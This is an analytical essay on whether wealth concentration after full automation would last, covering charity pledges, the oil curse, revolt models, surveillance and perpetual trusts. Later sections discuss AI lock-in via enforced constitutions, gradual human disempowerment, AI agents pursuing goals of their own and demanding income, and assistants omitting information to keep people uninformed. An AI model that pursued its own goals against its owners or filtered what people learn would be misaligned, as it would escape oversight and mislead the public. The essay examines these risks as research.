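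The blogger Scott Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt that inequality after automation would be both lasting and terrible, in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Some of them are about whether such a society would arise or last. AI might kill everyone, for instance, or voters might tax the great fortunes away, which he finds pretty likely. Others are about how bad it would be:

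- The rich might move to planets of their own, so that the average person never met anyone with a different level of wealth.
- There might be nothing left for money to buy except prestige goods, such as old works of art and land on Earth.
- People might live in virtual worlds, where anyone could be the richest person around.

Alexander admits that these scenarios are unprovable science fiction. They weaken the claim that inequality must feel terrible, but they do little to answer the essay he was responding to, which already allowed that everyone might live well. Its best case was "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". People would be comfortable, but their importance would depend on what they or someone close to them had done before automation, and nobody could raise their standing by being good at something.

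### Comfort that depends on someone else

A person can also be comfortable and unfree. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), defines freedom as not living under another's arbitrary power. By this definition, a slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time and the slave has every reason to flatter him. The more familiar view is that people are free as long as nobody actually stops them from doing what they want.

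A woman who receives $88,000 a year from a foundation that has never cut anyone off may still keep quiet in public about a law she hates if the foundation's directors support it. Nobody has threatened her, and she is better off than most people are today, but she has to consider the directors' wishes and they never have to consider hers. The income is also less safe than it looks. If there were a 2 percent chance each year that whoever controlled it would end it, a newborn would have only a 55 percent chance of still receiving it at 30.

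Retired people already live on payments from the state, and few would say they are dominated. Pettit can explain this, because he doesn't count power as arbitrary if the people subject to it can control it. Pensioners can vote, and they can sue if the government withholds what they are legally owed. The same $88,000 could therefore be a right in one country and a favour in another. Zvi thinks support would be charity once the people receiving it had no leverage. He also accepts other people owning galaxies only if politics is stable, so he disagrees with those who fear dependence less than it first seems.

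Alexander suggests another way out of dependence, although he offers it as a point about inequality. He imagines that everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 and some people invest half. With the thousandfold yearly returns he assumes for the first years, a saver would have $25 million after a year. Even at a return of 20 percent, someone who invested $25,000 a year would have about $650,000 after ten years, which would bring in $130,000 a year, far more than the basic income. At 4 percent, she would have about $300,000, which would bring in only $12,000 a year.

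The high returns that concentrate ownership at the top would also let people who saved part of their allowance quickly become independent of it. But the allowance would have to be well above what people need to live on and last for the first decade or so, and small savers would have to earn roughly the same returns as large ones. Anyone who spent the whole allowance, or lost all of it to rent, would remain dependent.

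This is why some writers on equality care about who owns property as well as who receives income. O'Neill's *Justice Power and Participatory Socialism* examines how Piketty's later proposals would spread economic power as well as redistribute income and wealth, and places them in the same tradition as James Meade's.

### What owners have offered to give

Owners might share without being forced to. The best-known scheme is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020. AI companies would sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became enormous compared with world output. They would sign early, while they were unlikely to owe anything, so the promise would cost them little at the time.

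The clause is weak because the gains might go to other owners. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, each of the four leading AI companies earns a profit of about 0.015 percent of world output. A clause that applied only to profits above 1 percent of world output would collect nothing, even though the four companies pay almost $40 trillion a year to suppliers who have not signed it.

OpenAI once had a similar rule. Investors could make up to 100 times what they put in, and any profit beyond that would go to the company's non-profit arm. Alexander, writing when OpenAI was planning to drop this cap, thought the cap was about as socially responsible as an AI company could get. The October 2025 restructuring replaced it with a stake of about 26 percent for the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

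The public does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, but much worse if it becomes rich enough to fit the dystopia thesis. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion under the 100-fold cap, so that they could take out at most $1 trillion. If the company paid out $500 billion, the non-profit would get nothing under the cap and $130 billion with a 26 percent stake. If it paid out $20 trillion, the non-profit would get $19 trillion under the cap and $5.2 trillion with the stake.

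Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the OpenAI foundation's tax filing. The foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity, and gave away about $41 million that year, or a fortieth of 1 percent. It had only just received most of that wealth, so the low rate of giving is little evidence of its intentions. In early December 2026, the Chinese business news site TMTPost reported in *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* ("OpenAI's non-profit foundation reaches $167 billion in assets") that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million. Giving had sped up, but the approved grants were still less than 1 percent of its assets. Its priorities include disease research and reducing the harms of AI,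 which are worthwhile but don't give people an income.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *Voluntary, revocable*, notes that the company's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients, and they can't sell most of their shares yet.

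In a separate commitment, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a fund that starts with 5 percent of the company's shares and may pay money directly to particular groups of people. The board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value. If those rises compound, a tenfold increase in value would allow five additions, which could bring the fund to about 15 percent. This is a sensible way to make giving grow as wealth becomes more concentrated, but the board can decline to add anything. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) also predicts that pressure for profits will test the company's commitments now that it has outside shareholders.

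These sums are huge for charity but small compared with national income. Canelakes values the fund, together with employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts, at about $136 billion at the debut price. The founders' pledges and the OpenAI Foundation's assets bring the total to about $415 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $1,200 to each American. If the donors kept the capital invested at a 20 percent annual return and paid out only the returns, each person would get about $240 a year.

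Voluntary giving could still pay for the $88,000 if enough owners took part. When nearly all income goes to capital, providing a tenth of output takes the income from about a tenth of the capital. The richest 1 percent of American households hold about half of all stocks, so they could provide this by giving up a fifth of their holdings. It would also be enough if the owners of a quarter of those holdings kept a pledge like that of Anthropic's founders.

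The record of such pledges is poor. In 2010, Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge, whose signers promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), a report by the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning Washington think tank, found that eight of 22 American signers who had died had met the pledge, as had only one living couple. The original signers who were still billionaires had become much richer since 2010, even after inflation. Many of them have already given billions, and some may yet give the rest away in their wills. But their fortunes grew faster than they gave money away, and higher returns in an automated economy would make that harder to avoid.

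Giving away shares doesn't always mean giving away power. Anthropic's founders will together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, though a separate trust can appoint most of the board. Each founder keeps a say in how to cast those votes while holding at least 2 percent of the ordinary shares he or she had at the stock market debut, so a founder could give away 98 percent of them and keep that say (Sataua 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Amodei has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The pledge would greatly reduce the founders' wealth if they kept it, but their control of the company could stay the same.

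## What leverage would people have without their work?

People who live on payments from a government or a foundation are safer if the payer needs something from them. At present, governments and owners need ordinary people to work, to pay taxes on their wages, and to serve as soldiers and police. Governments and owners also have to worry that people will revolt.

Work gives people leverage because they can withhold it. Borretti argues in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that people can in effect veto a political order by no longer contributing to it. In April 1893, Belgian workers began a general strike after parliament rejected votes for all men, and within about a week parliament gave every man over 25 a vote (and some men two or three). Under full automation, the same strike would cost owners almost nothing if labour's share of income had fallen close to zero, as it does in Restrepo's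 model.

The power to strike might grow before it disappeared. If machines did 95 percent of the tasks in an economy and every task were still essential, the people doing the other 5 percent could bring the economy to a halt. But they would probably use that power to raise their own pay, and might do little for people who had already lost their jobs.

Taxes on wages give governments a financial interest in how well people do. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four fifths of US federal revenue, so the government collected more when people were healthy, skilled and employed. If nearly all income went to owners of capital, the government would depend on them for revenue and would lose money if it displeased them.

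Soldiers and police can refuse orders. In early 1917, troops in Petrograd joined the crowds they had been ordered to shoot, and the tsar abdicated within days. A ruler with an army of obedient machines would need to keep only a few commanders and engineers loyal. Owners of capital would depend on that ruler too, because property rights rest on a state's power to enforce them, as the AI researcher Jan Kulveit points out in *Post AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026).

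### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine begin by asking why powerful organisations look after people at all. Their answer is that people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who holds power, by voting or by threatening a regime. A government that lives on taxes therefore builds schools, roads and reliable courts. Educated people earn more and pay more tax, and are also better placed to demand things.

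A government that gets most of its money from oil has little financial reason to invest in its people. It needs to get the oil out of the ground and to the port, and better schools won't add much to its revenue. Drago and Laine think AI will resemble oil more than it resembles the steam engine, because it takes enormous amounts of capital, a few companies and states will control it, and it will earn money without most people's help. Governments and firms that get most of their money from AI would then stop investing in people, and people without an income would have no way to make them start again.

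They expect this curse to be stronger than the one that comes with oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need human officials and soldiers. In an earlier version of the argument, *By Default Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI*, Laine stressed that he was worried about more than inequality between people. He thought that society as a whole would have less reason to care about humans, and that people who already had power would become harder to remove.

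Drago and Laine also argue that competition between countries would discourage generosity, since a state that taxed its AI companies to pay a basic income could fall behind its rivals. How far it fell behind would depend on the size of the income. Suppose a fully automated economy grows by 18 percent a year, each dollar of yearly output needs three dollars of capital, and all the money for the basic income would otherwise have been invested. If the income costs 2 percent of output, growth slows to about 17.3 percent, and after 50 years the country's economy is a quarter smaller than that of an otherwise identical rival that paid nothing. If it costs 10 percent, growth slows to about 14.7 percent, and after 50 years the country's output is less than a quarter of its rival's.

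After tenfold growth, it would take a tenth of output to pay each American $88,000 a year, which would be a serious handicap in an arms race. After fiftyfold growth, the same income would take 2 percent. Competition is therefore a better argument against generosity in the first decades than in the long run.

Pensioners are a problem for the theory. Most of them don't work or serve in armies, yet Social Security and Medicare take up about a third of the US federal budget. Votes evidently give people some leverage even after they stop working. Drago and Laine can reply that pensioners are a minority, and that the workers who pay for them expect to be pensioners one day. Nobody knows what would happen to pensions in a country where most people of every age neither worked nor served in the army.

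### What oil wealth has done to governments

Oil states are the closest existing thing to a country that doesn't need its people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, inside and outside the Middle East. He found some support for several explanations, including that oil governments can tax people lightly and hand out favours, so people demand less of a say, and that they can afford larger security forces. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he wrote that developing countries had become much more democratic since about 1980, but only those without oil.

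Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparisons between countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and it was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. In general they did not, and some of the tests pointed to a slight increase in democracy.

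In 2014 Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments took over their oil industries, and after that, oil made a transition to democracy less likely. This is a good reply, and it fits the intelligence curse, which depends on who receives the money. It also means that the best evidence for the curse covers only a few decades.

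Countries that were already democracies have done much better. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study that found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts, long before it found oil. Most of the countries leading in AI, except China, are in a similar position. However, Norway's government gets only about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, and the rest comes mostly from people and firms that it still needs.

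Alaskans' votes have kept their state's dividend alive, but residents can't rely on its size. Since 1982 the state has paid them a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 1999, 83 percent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on the state budget. But in 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor vetoed half the money for the dividend, cutting it from about $2,050 a person to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. The next governor won office promising full dividends, but the legislature continued to pay less.

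The autocracies of Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to what rulers feared. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during an armed rebellion, so he had a strong reason to win people over.

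Drago and Laine doubt that a regime's fear of unrest would protect people for long, since a regime that had bought off its population could go back to repression. Oman's record only weakly supports this. The government defeated the rebels in the mid-1970s and kept expanding public services for decades. But it still had reason to worry, and when protests broke out in 2011, the sultan promised 50,000 new jobs.

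The Gulf states also suggest that work alone doesn't give people power. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens are about a tenth of the population, and foreigners do most of the work. The governments look after their citizens very well, although the economy could run without most of them. The foreign workers are essential, but they have few rights, because an employer can easily replace any one of them and the government can deport those who cause trouble. Bargaining power seems to depend on being hard to replace or, like Gulf citizens, hard to get rid of.

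### Why frightened elites gave people the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, offer a theory of how fear of revolt leads to lasting rights. They ask why the small elites who ran most Western countries in the nineteenth century extended the vote even though they must have expected poorer voters to tax them.

The following numbers are only an illustration. A country produces 100 a year, of which the poor receive 10 and the elite 90. A revolt destroys 40. If it succeeds, the poor get the remaining 60, and if it fails, they get nothing. With a 50 percent chance of success, revolt is worth 30 to the poor on average, so the elite must give up 20 to make them prefer peace. This is a good bargain for the elite, who still have 70. With a 10 percent chance, revolt is worth only 6, which is less than the poor already have, and the elite can give nothing.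 The dividing line is at about 17 percent. (In Acemoglu and Robinson's own model, a revolt always succeeds, and the amount it destroys varies.)

So far, the elite could prevent a revolt by paying the poor. But the threat of revolt is temporary. Suppose the poor can threaten a revolt in only one year out of ten, perhaps because they can organise only during a recession, and that victory would bring them 60 a year from then on. Over twenty years, a revolt now is worth 600 to them on average. The elite can promise to share its income, but nothing makes it keep the promise in quiet years. Even if it handed over the whole 100 in every dangerous year, the poor could expect only about 460 over the twenty years, so they would do better to revolt whatever the elite promised.

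The vote can give the poor lasting leverage because they are the majority. Once they can vote, they set taxes themselves, whether or not there is a threat of unrest.

Oddly, the model implies that people who constantly threaten the elite are less likely to get the vote. If the poor in the example could threaten a revolt in six years out of ten, the elite could keep the peace by paying them about 42 in each of those years. The poor would accept because they could count on enough such years. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state in the 1880s without giving workers more political power.

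The timing of reforms gives the theory some support. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and the Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901. Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015) adds that democratic reforms in Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands followed the revolutions of 1848 in France and Germany. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found more direct evidence in England's riots of 1830, in which farm labourers smashed threshing machines. In the election of 1831, places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform.

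Acemoglu and Robinson accept that other causes contributed, such as changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class. They think these mattered most for votes for women.

Full automation would change two numbers in the illustration. A revolt's chance of success might fall to 1 percent if machines guarded the state, and the poor might receive nothing if they had also lost their wages. People with nothing would find even a desperate revolt worth trying, but a 1 percent chance of success is worth only 0.6, so the elite could prevent a revolt by giving the poor 0.6 out of 100. In a US economy that had grown tenfold, that would be about $5,300 a year per person. People would need about a 17 percent chance of success to defend the $88,000.

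Elites might also find a way to make promises they couldn't break. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for the Nobel prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared, works through a simple version of the model in which both sides can bind themselves. The elite then never extends the vote, because a binding deal is a cheaper way to keep the peace. Trammell and Patel note that it may be much easier to commit AI agents to a policy than to commit people. If owners could hand a fund to a machine that nobody could reprogramme, the public might get a secure income but no say in anything else.

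Citizens who already have the vote could lose it. Acemoglu and Robinson added coups to their theory in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001). Democracies redistribute, which gives the rich a motive to overthrow them, especially in very unequal countries. If voters in the illustration raised the income of the poor from 10 to 40, the elite would gain 30 a year from a coup that undid this. They would have reason to attempt one if it cost less than that, and an army of machines would lower the cost because the plotters wouldn't need to win over any soldiers.

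According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, democracies last partly because parties and trade unions develop that would lose a great deal if democracy fell, and because the public gains better control over the army. Full automation would weaken unions, and control of an automated army would depend on who could give it orders. The Academy also points out that all 27 countries classified as democracies in 1920 were democracies in 2020, but this comparison leaves out the years in between, when Germany, for example, was a dictatorship.

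### Armies that needed everyone

Rulers have sometimes had to concede a great deal to get soldiers. *The Intelligence Curse* describes how effective but scarce bronze weapons let a small class of chariot warriors dominate the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population, and as massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread and inequality fell. The evidence from that period is thin, and much else changed along with the weapons.

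In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied taxes in twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments taxed the rich heavily mainly during and after wars that required mass armies. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Countries that stayed out of the First World War raised their top rates much less.

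In a study of inheritance taxes in 19 countries, Scheve and Stasavage found that extending the vote had little effect on its own, while mass mobilisation for war had a large one. This seems to conflict with Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that extending the vote led to redistribution. Both could be right, because voters can redistribute through schools and pensions as well as through taxes on the rich. But the result is a reason to doubt that the vote alone would produce heavy taxes on fortunes.

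Scheve and Stasavage explain heavy wartime taxes on the rich by fairness more than by bargaining. When a government conscripted poor men to fight while factory owners profited from the war, people thought it fair to conscript wealth too. They think this argument has lost its force because modern armies rely on precise weapons and need fewer people, and an automated army would need hardly any. If they are right about fairness, another fairness argument might work. Voters could say that AI systems learned from what everybody wrote, so everybody should share in the proceeds. This claim probably would not move people as strongly as the deaths of conscripts did.

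### Disruption as leverage

Trammell and Patel accept that people would no longer be needed for production but don't think democracy would have to fall as a result. Power can also come from the ability to cause damage, and new technology may spread that ability. They know how dangerous this is, but hope societies can find ways to leave a limited amount of such power in many hands, enough for people to "demand a say in how laws are written". They compare it to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work and which people began going to the gym to maintain once they stopped doing physical work.

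Goldstein and Salib take a similar view, starting from Acemoglu and Robinson's model. They accept that states may get better at detecting plots, but expect the same technologies to make powerful weapons cheaper and easier to obtain. If so, rulers might have more to fear from citizens than they do now, and would gain more from a credible promise to share.

This kind of leverage is less useful to a majority than a strike. A strike needs many people to join, so it tends to serve demands that many people share, while a small group can cause disruption whatever everyone else wants. Paying off one group also does little to protect a ruler from the others. If each of a hundred groups independently had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63.4 percent, and satisfying one group would reduce it only to 63.0 percent. A ruler would have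 to keep nearly everyone content or watch nearly everyone, and if watching were cheaper, the threat could make people less free.

The threat would also become less believable as people became better off. In the illustration, rebels who succeed get 60, but people who only disrupt the economy destroy output and gain nothing directly. Someone with no income might risk that, but someone with $88,000 a year probably wouldn't, and a ruler would know it. The leverage would therefore be weakest once people had used it to win a comfortable life and needed it to defend what they had.

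Trammell and Patel's gym comparison is better than this, because it implies that a society would design the arrangement in advance and limit it. The society could, for example, require the consent of many independent people before an automated army could act against citizens. But such a rule is a political institution that somebody would have to enforce.

Goldstein and Salib also suggest that AI agents might have goals of their own and demand a share of income, so that a ruler couldn't replace a rebellious public with obedient machines. That could restrain a ruler, but it would help people only if the AI agents wanted things that were also good for people. It also gives up the assumption that the machines obey their owners. But in a podcast about their paper, Goldstein and Salib discuss how AI could make autocracy more competitive, since loyal AI officials and soldiers could replace the human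 supporters whom an autocrat now has to keep happy.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. People have some influence openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems can't run without them, and AI would make all three less dependent on people.

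In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that people answer worries about one system by pointing to another. When he says workers will lose their economic power, people tell him the state will redistribute. When he says the state will depend less on people, they tell him culture and democratic institutions will keep it honest, and when he doubts that, they go back to economics or government. He finds each answer reasonable on its own, but objects that the same cause weakens every system at once. If three safeguards each had an independent 30 percent chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be less than 3 percent. If one cause brought them all down together, that chance could be as high as 30 percent.

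The objection applies quite well to *Liberalism Forever*, although Kulveit wrote before it appeared. Goldstein and Salib rely on democracy to correct markets, and partly on the threat of revolt to keep rulers committed to democracy. The objection applies less well to Trammell and Patel, even though Kulveit thinks they take too much for granted about government and property. They say that a society shouldn't assume democracy will survive full automation by default, and they look for a source of power that doesn't depend on work.

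Kulveit's argument is strongest as a warning against counting the same safeguard several times, but it doesn't establish that any particular safeguard would fail. His premise is that institutions serve people mostly because people are useful to them. Pensioners and the citizens of Qatar are partial exceptions. Norway's courts and elections also kept working after the government gained a large income that didn't depend on its citizens. But Norway, like every other oil state, still has human soldiers, police and civil servants.

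## What could keep such an order in place for generations?

Human soldiers and police can refuse orders. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 major campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. They attribute this partly to peaceful crowds being better at persuading soldiers, police and officials to change sides. If obedient machines replaced those people, protesters would lose that advantage, and peaceful protest might work no better than armed revolt.

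Even now, soldiers' refusals don't always save protesters. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing, and the government imprisoned him and found other commanders who would. Machines would let rulers survive any number of refusals. But a machine army protects whoever can command it, so it defends rulers much better against a crowd than against a rival within the regime who obtains the command codes.

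### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI already helps to suppress unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts, including about 28,000 that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies. Local agencies bought more facial-recognition software in the quarter after an outbreak of unrest.

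It is harder to tell whether the software works, because the places that buy the most of it also have the most unrest. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest, mainly on days when people elsewhere in China are also protesting. They tested whether weather that favoured protest led to fewer protests in places where the police already had more software than in places where they had less.

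In places with one standard deviation more software, the effect of the weather was about a quarter smaller. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect was about half as large. Cameras without the software made no difference, nor did AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought. Police forces with more software later hired fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks.

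The study is carefully designed, but nobody assigned the software at random, and some versions of the main estimate fall just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Reducing weather-driven protest by a quarter is also much easier than preventing a revolution. Beraja and colleagues don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

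Their other result may matter more over generations. Companies that won security contracts after unrest released about 49 percent more software over the next two years, including software for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. In this industry, government spending on repression supported innovation, whereas people who expect autocracies to fail often expect them to fall behind technologically, as the Soviet Union did.

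### Paying for quiet

Rulers can also use handouts to discourage rebellion. From 58 BC the Roman state gave free grain to citizens in the capital, and under the emperor Augustus about 200,000 of them received it. His successor Tiberius took the election of magistrates away from the people in AD 14, but the handouts, later in bread, continued for about four centuries, until the Vandals captured the North African fields that supplied them. A population can evidently live on its rulers' handouts for centuries without any formal power.

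The emperors had reason to keep paying. When grain ran short under Claudius, a crowd in the forum pelted him with crusts. Modern governments face similar reactions. In *Austerity and Anarchy*, the economists Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth found that riots, demonstrations and strikes in Europe between 1919 and 2008 became more common when governments cut spending, while tax increases had little effect.

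The payment needed to prevent a revolt would be hard to judge, but overpaying would cost little. In the earlier illustration, about $5,300 a year per person was enough to keep the peace when a revolt had a 1 percent chance of success. In an American economy ten times today's size, raising the payment to $8,000 as a precaution would cost another 0.3 percent of output.

All this assumes that rulers still have something to fear. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that rich countries built welfare states to prevent revolution, and that elites who no longer depended on the masses would have no incentive to support a basic income. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic scenario. If he is right, enforcement and payments are substitutes, and better surveillance would make the payments smaller. The order might be equally stable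 whether it relied on enforcement or payments, but most people would live very differently.

Generous payments might weaken politics even without any threat. *A Brave New World in the Making*, a critique of the socialist hope for automated luxury, argues that work is the root of democratic agency and that a society without it could become a centrally ruled world of private enjoyment. Retired people are a difficulty for this argument, because Americans over 65 vote at much higher rates than those under 25, though they learned their politics during decades when other people needed their work.

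### Controlling what people know

Censorship can work even when it is easy to evade. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools to get around China's internet controls and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did little to get them to read politically sensitive news. But when the researchers temporarily encouraged them to read foreign news, many kept reading it afterwards, and their beliefs and political attitudes changed.

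The experiment suggests that a government can keep most people uninformed as long as nothing prompts them to look for information. This control is fragile, since a short prompt had lasting effects, but AI assistants could strengthen it. If most people got their answers from a few assistants, whoever ran them could leave out anything that might prompt people to look further, and nobody would come across a blocked page.

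The philosopher William MacAskill goes much further in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). He expects that a future dictator could choose the preferences of AI citizens, and eventually of human children. Such a regime wouldn't need to watch its citizens, because they would sincerely support it. Nobody can do this to people today, so it is more of a worry for the distant future than for the first decades after automation.

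### Trusts and founders' shares

Owners have long tried to control their property after death. Under the English fee tail, an estate passed whole to the next heir, who couldn't freely sell it. Trammell and Patel note that most Western countries abolished such arrangements one to two centuries ago. English and American courts also limited most private trusts to roughly one lifetime plus 21 years.

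Many American states have since abolished or relaxed that limit, including South Dakota, which abolished it in 1983. The law professors Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated in 2005 that about $100 billion in trust money had moved to states without the limit. A perpetual trust that earned 20 percent a year and paid out half of that would double about every seven years, and no heir could squander the capital. An AI trustee might enforce the terms more strictly than a human would, because nobody could persuade it to bend them.

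Companies also have arrangements that can keep control in the same hands. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share owned by a company of their own. Fortune reported in October 2026 that this control ends once that company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Unless others can take the founders' places, the arrangement can't outlast them by much. The trust's power over Anthropic's board has no end date, although Anthropic can amend the trust's terms.

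Legal devices such as perpetual trusts can help a family keep its place in a stable order, but they do little to make the order stable, because they hold property together only while a state enforces them. Legislatures that permit perpetual trusts can abolish them, as earlier legislatures abolished the fee tail. Japan's zaibatsu, conglomerates that a few families controlled, lost much of their freedom to wartime regulation, and the American occupation then broke them up.

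### The shocks that used to break up fortunes

The historian Walter Scheidel (2017) argues in *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality* that four kinds of shock produced every large fall in inequality on record: wars that mobilise whole populations, revolutions that remake society, state collapse and deadly epidemics. Stability, he writes, favoured inequality in societies as different as Pharaonic Egypt and Victorian England. The effects of each shock faded as populations recovered, new states formed and taxes came down. He thinks all four are now dormant and that nothing comparable has replaced them. On this view, a lasting concentration of wealth is the historical norm and needs no special explanation.

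Other scholars think Scheidel gives peaceful change too little credit for reducing inequality. Iacono (2018), in *Book Review*, points to Finland between 1850 and 1900 and Norway between 1892 and 1914, where inequality fell without a war or disaster. Scheidel attributes the growth of trade unions partly to the world wars, but Iacono replies that Nordic unions owed much more to developments in working life.

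The broadest challenge comes from the economist Daniel Waldenström (2024), who finds in *Wealth and History* that lasting equalisation came from ordinary households accumulating wealth of their own and didn't need wars or progressive taxes. A review of his book on the subject by the Independent Institute, a Californian think tank, reports that housing and pension funds grew from about a quarter of all wealth in 1890 to nearly three quarters in 2010. The wealth of the poorer 90 percent grew 26-fold in the United States and 80-fold in Britain. According to VoxEU's *Wealth and history*, his revised figures for total wealth relative to income show no lasting break at the world wars, except in Germany.

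Waldenström better explains why equality lasted after 1945, while Scheidel has a strong case about the war years, when the income shares of the richest fell fastest. But if Waldenström is right about the past, that gives little reason for optimism about full automation. Households bought their homes and pensions largely out of wages, so if wages disappeared, this peaceful route to equality would close to anyone with no other income to save.

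Automation would also change how violent shocks affect inequality. Past epidemics reduced it by making workers scarce. In the formula used earlier, with an elasticity of 0.5 and one unit of capital per worker, the death of a third of the workers raises the survivors' wage by 33 percent and cuts the return on capital by 41 percent. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, the same deaths change neither the wage nor the return.

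War could still destroy data centres, and governments might still seize fortunes to pay for the fighting. But they would no longer need millions of conscripts to risk their lives, and that sacrifice used to be a strong reason to tax the rich. Revolutions would become harder for the reasons already given.

State collapse is the shock that automation would change least. Rich people lose most when a state falls apart because they are its "beneficiaries", as Scheidel puts it in Stanford News' *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality*. But owners whose machines could guard their property might need the state less. For everyone else, collapse would be a terrible way to become more equal, particularly if the payments they lived on stopped.

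### Institutions that don't forget

Human institutions drift because their members die, disagree and lose track of what the founders meant. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by AI as capable as people could avoid this and pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years.

Forethought's essay describes how a dominant power might write a constitution, train an AI system to enforce it, and give that system authority over the machines that serve as police and soldiers. The power would store copies of the system in many places. As later versions learned and changed, it would reload the original to check whether they still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares reloading the original to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever judges disagree about the American constitution.

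Copying makes accidental loss extremely unlikely. Suppose ten sites each have an independent 1 percent chance of losing their copy in a given year, and the other sites replace any copy that is lost. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. The main danger is a single event that affects every copy, such as a war or a flaw in the original. If such an event had a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, the institution would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years.

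Goldstein and Salib object that the argument assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. They see no obvious path to one from a liberal democracy, where elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist partly to prevent one. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest rival groups might agree to let AI enforce a compromise between them. Goldstein and Salib accept that such a deal could be very strong and long-lasting, but don't see why the groups would prefer it to the contracts, elections and legislation that liberal societies already use to make commitments.

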